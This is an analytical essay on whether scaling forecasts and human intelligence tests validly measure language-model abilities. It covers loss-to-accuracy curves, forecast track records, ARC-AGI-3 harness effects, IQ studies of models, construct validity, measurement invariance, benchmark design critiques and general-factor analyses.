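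Mayilvahanan and colleagues found equal loss on the right answers, which is not the same as equal accuracy. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured accuracy and found that training runs of different sizes and kinds fell on a single curve against validation loss. But it averaged accuracy over five tasks, and an average can hide irregular results on individual tasks.

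Even if models with equal loss had equal accuracy on every task, forecasting could still be hard. Suppose that every model with a loss of 2.4 scores 26 per cent on some test. We still wouldn't know whether a model with a loss of 2.2 would score 27 or 60 per cent. The finding means that a single curve links loss to ability for a given training text, but the curve could have any shape below the lowest loss that anyone has reached. In their 2026 study of tuning, Lourie and colleagues rely on the correspondence between loss and ability, but note that the abilities are often impossible to predict in advance.

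### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer may care less about the average model's score than about the best score achievable with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models, most of which were trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, placed so that 98 per cent of models should score below it. At 10^24 operations, the curves reach 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

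The team fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98. This is a fairly loose test, since a share of 96 per cent would leave 4 per cent of models above the curve, twice as many as expected. On mathematics, newer models scored above the curve more often, and the curve kept shifting upward from one period to the next. Developers were getting more mathematical ability from the same pretraining compute, so no fixed relation between compute and score could have been right for both periods.

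These forecasts concern newer models rather than larger ones, because Zhang and colleagues checked them only at amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. A stable upper limit can also be predictable even if a developer can't tell whether a particular model will come close to it. Among models that had only been pretrained, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores after further training rose much more consistently.

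### Public forecasts and their outcomes

Researchers also forecast the best score that any AI system will reach by a certain date, and many recent forecasts were far too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts that Todd made on a panel after joining it in August 2025. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. The best score was already 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but systems had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

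Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20.

Not all forecasters were too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent; the result was 40.7 per cent. Respondents to the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, by 20 percentage points. Errors on the same benchmark varied widely between groups forecasting over different periods.

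Results like these refute forecasts of a low score by a given date. They are poor tests of the strong scaling hypothesis, because the forecasts specified a date rather than an amount of training compute. Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, answer-time computation and the software that lets a model work as an agent. All four improved over the period, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

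ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It shows how much performance can depend on the harness, the program that runs the model, passes it the state of the game and determines what it can remember between moves.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at release | ARC Prize's | Under 1% |
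| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's | About 70% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The first score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the second from Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Training compute can't explain the 37-point difference, because the model was the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra likewise reached 100 per cent only with a special set-up.

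In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that two settings could make a similar difference. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compacted its growing record of the game. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The low leaderboard scores were therefore partly due to the harness.

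The rise from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent on ARC Prize's own harness is harder to explain in this way, and it refutes any prediction that language-model systems would stay near zero in 2026. It still doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the newer models may also have had more or better reinforcement learning and used more computation while playing.

Forecasters can include answer-time computation in a formula instead of leaving it as an excuse. Krajewski and colleagues did this for HumanEval by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded:

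ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

In this version α and β are negative, so accuracy rises with training compute and with the number of attempts. The last term allows extra attempts to help larger models more than smaller ones. On runs with more compute or more attempts than the runs used to fit the formula, its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A comparable formula for agents would also have to specify the harness.

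### A version of the strong hypothesis that could fail

With these forecasting methods, researchers can make an exact claim, of the kind Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for, about an ability that small models barely have. The example here is working out what an unfamiliar ten-line computer program prints.

Suppose that researchers train models with up to 10^22 operations and measure very low success rates by sampling many answers to each programming question, as the PassUntil method does. In this invented example, the models succeed once in 10,000 attempts at 10^21 operations and once in 100 at 10^22, so −ln Q, where Q is the success rate, falls from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy will be 10 per cent at 10^23 operations and 32 per cent at 10^24. The researchers also forecast the held-out loss at 10^24. They then claim that models that reach this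 loss will get at least 20 per cent of the programs right, a threshold set below 32 per cent to leave some room for error.

| Part of the claim | Specification |
|---|---|
| Ability | Working out what an unfamiliar ten-line program prints |
| Test | 2,000 new programs, each printing a six-digit number, in two prompt formats |
| Metric | Exact match |
| Scale | 10^24 operations, 100 times the largest model in the fit |
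| Threshold | At least 20% in both formats, in at least two of three runs |
| Controls | Same mixture of text, design and tokens per parameter at every size; no reinforcement learning, tools or written-out reasoning |

Each choice deals with a known problem. New programs can't have appeared in the training text, and a six-digit answer makes lucky guesses very rare. Two formats guard against the kind of reversal that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. Three runs are needed because models that differ only in their random seed can learn different things. Banning written-out reasoning prevents computation at answer time from making up for a failure of training.

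Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers borrow preregistration from the social sciences and publish the design, hypotheses and planned analysis of such experiments before seeing the results. This would stop a team from choosing a favourable metric or threshold afterwards, and a public record would also reveal failed forecasts. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

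They also recommend using a range of linear and non-linear metrics. In this example, exact match decides whether the claim is true, but the researchers would also record the share of correct digits and the log probability of the right answer. If exact match rose from 1 to 32 per cent while log probability stayed on its predicted curve, the ability would have developed gradually. The claim doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly, so this result would refute only a version that did.

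| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Loss is as forecast, and at least two runs pass | The claim survives |
| Loss is as forecast, and at most one run passes | The claim is false |
| Loss is clearly higher than forecast | The claim about ability is untested |
| Accuracy is 90% | The claim survives, but the curve for accuracy was wrong |
| With a better prompt, the 10^22 model also scores 20% | The ability is not new at the larger scale |
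| A smaller model trained on more of the same text reaches the forecast loss but stays near 1% | Loss alone does not determine the ability |

The third outcome could let the team excuse a failed forecast by blaming a high loss on poor hyperparameters. The plan should allow a fixed number of repeats, perhaps one, and count another miss as a failure of the loss forecast. Checking for the last outcome requires an extra training run, but it tests the part of the strong hypothesis that connects ability with loss. If the smaller model failed, size or compute might still explain the larger model's success.

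A single failure would refute this claim, but an advocate could reply that ability follows from loss in general and that reading programs is an exception. To address this, researchers can apply the same forecasting rule to many abilities chosen beforehand. Suppose its advocates say the rule will be right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers test it on 20 abilities. A rule that good would get fewer than 12 right only about once in a hundred such tests, so the advocates could agree in advance to give it up if that happened. This calculation assumes that the forecasts fail independently. An error in the forecast loss could make all 20 forecasts wrong, so the researchers should check the forecast loss against the actual loss before they score any abilities.

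## Whether human intelligence tests are valid for language models

The strong scaling hypothesis is about cognitive abilities such as reasoning, which people use in many different tasks, whereas a forecast that a model will get at least 20 per cent of unfamiliar programs right is about a single task. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of cognitive abilities. Researchers and journalists now give the same tests to language models, but it is hard to work out what the scores measure in a model.

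### How a human test gets its meaning

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first standardised intelligence test, which compared a child's performance with what was typical at each age. As *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts, this work led to the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was originally the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (12 ÷ 10 × 100).

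The ratio makes little sense for adults, since a forty-year-old doesn't solve twice as many puzzles as a twenty-year-old. Modern tests compare people with others of a similar age instead:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Psychologists calculate it and the average from a norm sample, a group representing the people who will take the test. The American norm sample for the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) had 2,450 people. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the average has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84 per cent of the population. An IQ is therefore a person's position among others of the same age, and a language model has no age group.

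Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how designers usually choose a test's questions, called items. Designers start with a theory of the attribute, write items that should depend on it and give them to a sample of people. They then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why people who get some items right also tend to get certain others right. They drop items that don't fit the theory and repeat the process, keeping some data aside to check that the final set doesn't fit one sample merely by chance.

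Validating an intelligence test also requires evidence from outside the test, and all of this evidence comes from people. People who know more words tend to be better at arithmetic and visual puzzles, so psychologists expect a new test to correlate with older ones. They also compare its scores with outcomes such as school grades and job performance.

### What models score

In March 2023 the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal subtests of the WAIS and, in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Only about one person in 8,000 scores that high. A norm sample of 2,450 people would probably include nobody at that level, so the score would be an extrapolation even for a person. ChatGPT also failed the riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?", replying that it did not know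 which Sebastian the question meant.

A broader study, *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025), gave 18 models a 14-section IQ test with verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in August 2025. The table shows results from a news report on the study, *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026).

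| Models and questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with about 7 billion parameters, whole test | IQ of 89 to 110 |
| Largest models, whole test | IQ of 111 to 131 |
| Best models, text questions | IQ of about 125 |
| Best models, visual questions | IQ of about 103 |
| GPT-4, verbal questions | 79% right |
| GPT-4, numerical questions | 53% right |
| Best result on finding a missing number | No more than 20% right |
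| Every model, counting shapes hidden in a pattern | 0% right |

The models' uneven scores across sections are more informative than their averages. In people, verbal and overall IQ correlate so strongly that Roivainen could treat a high verbal score as a sign of high general intelligence. A person with an IQ of 125 on the text questions would be very unlikely to fail every item in one of the visual sections. The models' verbal scores, however, were poor predictors of their scores on the other sections.

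Instructions also changed the score. Microsoft's Bing Chat had three modes that ran the same system with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. A small model's score rose when it revised its answers after criticism from a large one, but a large model's score fell after criticism from a small one. A model's IQ score therefore depends on the whole set-up, much as scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness.

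Abdelkarim's team tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that a version of GPT 5.4 Pro that reads images scored 145 on Mensa Norway's online IQ test in April 2026. The best models may therefore no longer typically do poorly on visual puzzles.

The Mensa Norway questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on that test but 116 on an unpublished one. Memorized answers could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the tests.

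### Three accounts of construct validity

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, even when the test is for people. Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and asks which would suit language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", the lawful relations that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning, for instance, should correlate with working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and have little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores have the correlations that the theory predicts. To apply this to language models, researchers need to test many models on many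 abilities. Models that do better on the reasoning test should also do better on tests of working memory, but not necessarily on tests of emotional intelligence.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than the test itself, so a score can justify one conclusion but not another. If a model passes the bar exam, that may be good evidence that it would pass another bar exam, but a law firm that relies on the model to write briefs also assumes that it won't invent court cases, which the exam doesn't check. Sühr and colleagues give the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in deciding what reasoning is, because it concentrates on how people use the scores.

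In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To show that a reasoning test meets this standard for a language model, researchers would have to find something inside the network that amounts to reasoning ability, then show that changing it changes the score. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for now because researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as addition.

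Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition and are more hopeful about meeting it. Researchers can alter a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see what happens to its scores, which psychologists can't do with people. Baherwani and colleagues similarly restored a model's ability to copy a list by transferring attention patterns between checkpoints. By Borsboom's standard, there is better evidence that a copying test measures copying in a model than that any test measures reasoning. Establishing a broad attribute could take much longer. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and evidence for the distinction accumulated over decades.

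### Measurement invariance

All three accounts raise the question of whether a test works the same way in models as in people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the attribute have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

To answer the test item "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", a person who has never seen the sequence has to work out that each number is the sum of the previous two. A language model's training text probably contains this sequence, the Fibonacci numbers, many times, so the model can simply recall that 21 comes next. The table gives invented probabilities of a correct answer.

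| Reasoning ability | A person new to the sequence | A model that has memorised it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 98% |
| Average | 50% | 98% |
| High | 85% | 98% |

Measurement invariance requires the two columns to match. They don't, so a right answer is some evidence that a person reasons well but no evidence that a model does.

Psychologists often test for invariance with a simple equation for each item:

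X = α + λ·ξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item, ξ is the level of the attribute, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the attribute, and α is the expected score when ξ is zero. For the memorised sequence, λ is zero in the model and α is close to the top score. A weaker form of invariance requires λ to be the same in both groups but allows α to differ. Scores could then be used to compare reasoning between models, but a model and a person with the same score might still have different levels of ability.

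The problem can arise even when the same people take a test twice. In the 2024 blog post *Nonhuman Intelligence*, Cremieux describes a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of students who took medical admission exams. Scores on the first attempt correlated with intelligence but not with memory. On a retest, the correlation with intelligence fell and that with memory rose sharply. Only the first scores predicted the students' grades over three years. A model that has seen the questions in training is in some ways like a student retaking the exam.

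An item can also be harder for a model because of something other than the reasoning it requires. Maxim Lott, who ranked models in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), noticed that GPT-4 sometimes used the right logic on a visual puzzle but misread the picture. With the pictures, its score was too low to convert to an IQ. When Lott instead described the puzzles in enough detail for a blind person to draw them, GPT-4 scored 85, so at least some of the original difficulty had come from reading the pictures.

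Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality testing. On one item, respondents rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of the same questionnaire with GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers but only about 6 per cent in GPT-4's.

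This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 100 runs all came from one model and the differences between them came from random sampling of its answers. The team had to exclude 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. If a person filled in a questionnaire 100 times in an afternoon, the small differences between attempts would also reveal little about the structure of personality. Testing many different models would be fairer, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many of which developers had adapted from a few original models.

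Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this experiment. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the trait and the test apply to models. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

Similar average scores don't show that models have the trait either. Suppose a model picks "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, for every item on a personality test. Many items are reverse-scored, so agreeing a little earns 2 points instead of 4. If half the items are reversed, the model averages 3. Human averages on one such test ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have a normal human personality even though its answers didn't depend on the questions. Sühr and colleagues argue that such comparisons have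 little chance of refuting the claim that models have human traits.

*MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the MMPI, a long-established clinical personality inventory, is valid for language models. The researchers added a description of a trait to the prompt and checked whether the matching score moved in the expected direction. In large models given strong prompts, it did so in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Items on the same scale also gave consistent results, except in models that the inventory's own checks had flagged as answering erratically. However, an actor playing an anxious character would produce the same shift, so the result shows only that the inventory can detect an assigned role, and leaves open whether the model has a personality without one.

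Differences in how people and models work don't by themselves rule out comparing their test scores, though some critics think they do. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) lists several differences, such as that people have bodies and forget things gradually, and concludes that direct comparison is meaningless. But a stopwatch measures the speed of a horse and of a car equally well, though the two move in very different ways. Comparing test scores requires that the score depend on the attribute in the same way for people and models, which has to be checked for each test.

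The paper's other, more practical objection is that psychological tests call for short, precise answers, whereas developers train chatbots to give full explanations. This mismatch can distort scores, and could raise them as well as lower them. On the WAIS vocabulary test, for example, a more detailed definition earns two points instead of one, and ChatGPT's detailed answers got full marks.

### What a model's abilities are for

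The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to using human tests on models on different grounds. They argue that such tests work for people because psychologists have some idea of what human abilities are for. Language, problem-solving and cooperation have a long evolutionary history, and children develop them in a familiar order. Psychologists can therefore design tasks that require an ability in the way everyday life does, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call ecological validity. Scores on several such tasks correlate highly, which gives psychologists confidence that the tasks measure the same thing.

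Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Apes compete and cooperate with one another, so there is reason to expect them to have this ability and to perform consistently across different tests of it. There is no similar reason to expect this of language models. They conclude that theory-of-mind tests are uncorrelated and invalid for these models.

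That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Without an evolutionary story, we have less reason to expect the tests to correlate, but they might still correlate. The philosophers give no correlations for models, although researchers could obtain them by giving several theory-of-mind tests to a few dozen models. Psychologists also haven't always begun with an account of what an ability was for. In 1904, Charles Spearman inferred a general factor of intelligence from correlations between test scores.

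The argument is also less convincing for some abilities than for others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask what would count as success for a model's actions. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that pass a set of checks, they have specified what counts as success, so a programming test that resembles this work has a clear purpose. Nobody has specified anything comparable for theory of mind. One could argue that a model must simulate people's thoughts to predict what they write, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reply that this relies on the compression hypothesis, which is in doubt.

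*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* doesn't claim that models lack intelligence. It points out that a model may have abilities nobody yet knows how to measure, just as things were hot and cold before anyone invented the thermometer. Researchers who study animals and infants have faced similar difficulties, and the paper recommends learning from their methods, since a test that is valid for adults may assume that the subject can't succeed by memorising answers or exploiting short cuts.

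Researchers can also check ecological validity directly by comparing test scores with behaviour. According to Sühr and colleagues, Jung and colleagues did this in 2026 with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The models' ranking by questionnaire score did not match their ranking on related practical tasks, so Jung's team concluded that the questionnaires do not transfer to language models.

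### Where the IQ figures came from

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin write that commentators have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with one of 100. They call such scores "effectively meaningless" because the tests lack construct validity for language models. They cite only Cremieux's blog post, which doesn't contain the figure of 150.

The post is a response to Lott's ranking, in which Claude 3 became the first model to score above 100. GPT-4 scored 85, with an average of 13 right answers out of 35, while random guessing would earn a score of about 63.5. The figure of 150 for GPT-4 is much closer to the 155 that Roivainen estimated for ChatGPT from verbal subtests than to Lott's 85. The two numbers in the philosophers' paper therefore probably come from different kinds of test. Claude 3 scored higher than GPT-4 when Lott gave both the same test, although the paper's numbers make GPT-4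 look far ahead.

Cremieux tried to check whether intelligence test scores mean the same thing in a language model as in people. The blogger gave Claude 3 Opus a set of 26 visual pattern puzzles, described in words, 50 times and compared the results with data from people. A statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the human answers very well. It could not be fitted to Claude's answers because they barely varied from one run to the next. Cremieux suggests that this may be like testing one person repeatedly, and says the result doesn't prove that human and machine intelligence can't be compared.

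A second, more informative comparison showed that different groups of people tended to find the same puzzles hard, but Claude's successes and failures were not clearly related to theirs. To check whether the wording was responsible, Cremieux gave the verbal version to 36 people from an online chat service. Their results resembled other people's but had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's. With only 26 puzzles, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.32.

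This is reasonable evidence that Claude 3 Opus did not solve the puzzles as people do. It only weakly supports a general claim about language models, because it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, in a post that Cremieux wrote under a self-imposed one-hour limit. It shows that nobody had established what the scores meant, but it does not show that they meant nothing.

### Starting from a human theory of abilities

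Freiesleben agrees that human tests can't simply be transferred to models but thinks that human theories are still the best place to start. The theory Freiesleben chooses is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of how human abilities fit together. It has three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Continuing a sequence, solving a logical syllogism, planning several steps ahead |
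| Broad abilities | Reasoning, working memory, visual processing, processing speed |
| General factor | A single dimension that explains why the broad abilities correlate |

On this theory, no single task is enough to test reasoning. A high score on number sequences might come from familiarity with them, so a reasoning score should combine several tasks. It should also relate to the other broad abilities as the theory predicts.

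Freiesleben gives two reasons for using a human theory. A great deal of evidence already supports it, and it keeps technical terms close to their everyday meaning. When people hear that a model can reason, they assume it also has the abilities that usually go with reasoning in a person. A researcher who uses the word for something quite different will mislead them.

Freiesleben recommends a four-step procedure. Researchers first write down how the abilities should relate to one another. They then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that it covers the task properly, agrees with other benchmarks for the same task and predicts performance in real use. Next, they combine the tasks into scores for broad abilities and compare the correlations with the theory. Finally, they resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks or the theory. Testing models is easier than testing people in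 one respect, because a single model can take hundreds of tests, which would exhaust a human volunteer.

The last step raises Duhem's problem again. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a pattern the human theory doesn't predict. Either the tests are poor or the theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. That may be sensible, but if researchers always blamed the tests, the human theory would be unfalsifiable for models. They could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many predictions must fail, on benchmarks that have passed the earlier checks, before they revise the theory.

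Revising the nomological network also has a drawback, because on Cronbach and Meehl's account it changes what "reasoning" means. Two teams with different networks could agree on all of a model's scores but disagree about whether it reasons.

Some parts of the theory of human intelligence fit language models badly. Processing speed is a fairly stable characteristic of a person, but a model's speed depends as much on the hardware as on the model. A company can make a model answer twice as fast by running it on better chips, without changing its answers.

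Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), apply the same theory to artificial general intelligence, which they define as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten areas, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Storing new long-term memories was an especially serious weakness.

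Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measures from formative ones. In a reflective measure, an underlying attribute causes the individual scores, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. A formative measure is a weighted total that people construct, like a cost-of-living index. The score for general intelligence is formative, so it doesn't require a hidden attribute that causes success in all ten areas. The total therefore doesn't have to meet Borsboom's demand, though each part still has to measure what its name suggests.

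If ten areas are weighted equally, a system with perfect scores in nine and no ability to form lasting memories would score 90 per cent, but it might be useless for a job that takes months to learn. Equal weights can be more or less useful for a given purpose, but nobody can show that they are true or false.

### Scores as predictors

People who use models may not care what a test measures as long as it predicts something useful. Abdelkarim and colleagues defend IQ tests partly as a standard benchmark for tracking models' progress relative to human norms. Messick and Kane's account allows for this practical defence, because a modest conclusion needs less support than a claim about intelligence.

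The claim that a score predicts useful work is also easy to test. Suppose a company wants a model to fill in tax forms. It could give 30 models a set of pattern puzzles and 500 old tax returns, and see whether the models that did better on the puzzles also made fewer mistakes on the returns. If they didn't, the company would have no reason to use the puzzles.

Even if puzzle scores predicted accuracy on tax forms, that might only be because both rise with training compute, since newer and larger models tend to do better at most things. The company should check whether adding the puzzle scores improves on a prediction from compute or release date alone. The scores could also stop predicting accuracy once developers began to train models on similar puzzles, as happened with the students who retook their medical exams.

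The strongest evidence for the pragmatic view concerns rankings. Sühr and colleagues discuss work by Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they rank models reliably. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed much the same. Later work found that this stability holds only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats most people on one test may not beat them on another.

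The pragmatic reply therefore supports using test scores but not the IQ scale. An IQ of 125 predicts something about a person because psychologists have followed many people with similar scores. A prediction about a model would have to come from data on other models, and comparing the model with a human norm sample would add nothing to it.

### Benchmarks made for machines

Replacing human tests with benchmarks designed for models doesn't remove the problem of validity. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over all questions. A developer could raise a model's score by training it further on law, but as Sühr and colleagues say, it would be absurd to claim that this had increased the model's general intelligence.

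In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how common such weaknesses are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area. The table lists the team's eight recommendations alongside some of its findings, including several about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the team used as an example.

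| Recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions are contested |
| Measure only that | 21.1% required structured output formats, which can be difficult in themselves |
| Choose representative questions | 12.3% used only data that were readily available |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
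| Prepare for questions leaking into training data | Models did markedly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's creators did not |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered evidence for it |

The low figure for statistics matters because small differences in score often mean nothing. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions at the same success rates, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the gap would be convincing.

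When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers for the review, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The review's percentages are therefore approximate, especially where reviewers had to judge whether a definition was contested. Its sample also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the conferences.

Poor sampling can limit what a benchmark predicts even when every question is sound. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle larger numbers.

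Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its creators wrote new questions, allowed for arithmetic slips by giving their model a calculator, and reported how much results varied between runs. Citing the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general is harder to justify, because the problems also require reading comprehension and cover only one kind of reasoning. An advocate of the strong scaling hypothesis could therefore correctly forecast a model's GSM8K score without showing that the model's ability to reason had grown.

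## Whether language models have a general factor of ability, and what it measures

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that scores on different human tests need not correlate in language models as they do in people. Anyone with scores for enough models can check this. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and the correlations are stronger than those between human test scores. Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, mathematics and programming, so it doesn't settle their claim about theory of mind. It also doesn't show why the scores correlate. They might all depend on a shared ability to reason, or larger models might be better at everything.

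### Extracting a general factor

People who score well on one kind of cognitive test tend to score well on the rest, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman inferred a general factor from it. Across a wide range of human tests, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) calculates correlations between tests across 591 language models. The table gives the results for four of its 12 tests.

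| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | US history | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| WinoGrande | 0.95 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1 |

Principal component analysis reduces a table like this to a few dimensions. It puts every test on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first principal component, and its correlation with a test is that test's loading. Here the loadings are 0.93, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.79. Their squares average 0.83, so one dimension accounts for 83 per cent of the variance in the four tests. Factor analysis is similar but is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so it usually gives a lower figure.

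In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Such percentages depend on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 54 per cent of the variance in a set of 12 tests and 63 per cent in a set of four. Even if the four tests were unrelated, it would explain 25 per cent. A general factor therefore looks stronger when there are fewer benchmarks.

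A large first component doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small, unrelated processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. If each test uses a random half of a large pool of such processes, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, could produce positive correlations among all the tests in the same way.

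### How strong the factor is in language models

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed results from 29 models and found three factors, which it identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It includes the caveat that the result of any factor analysis depends on the tasks included.

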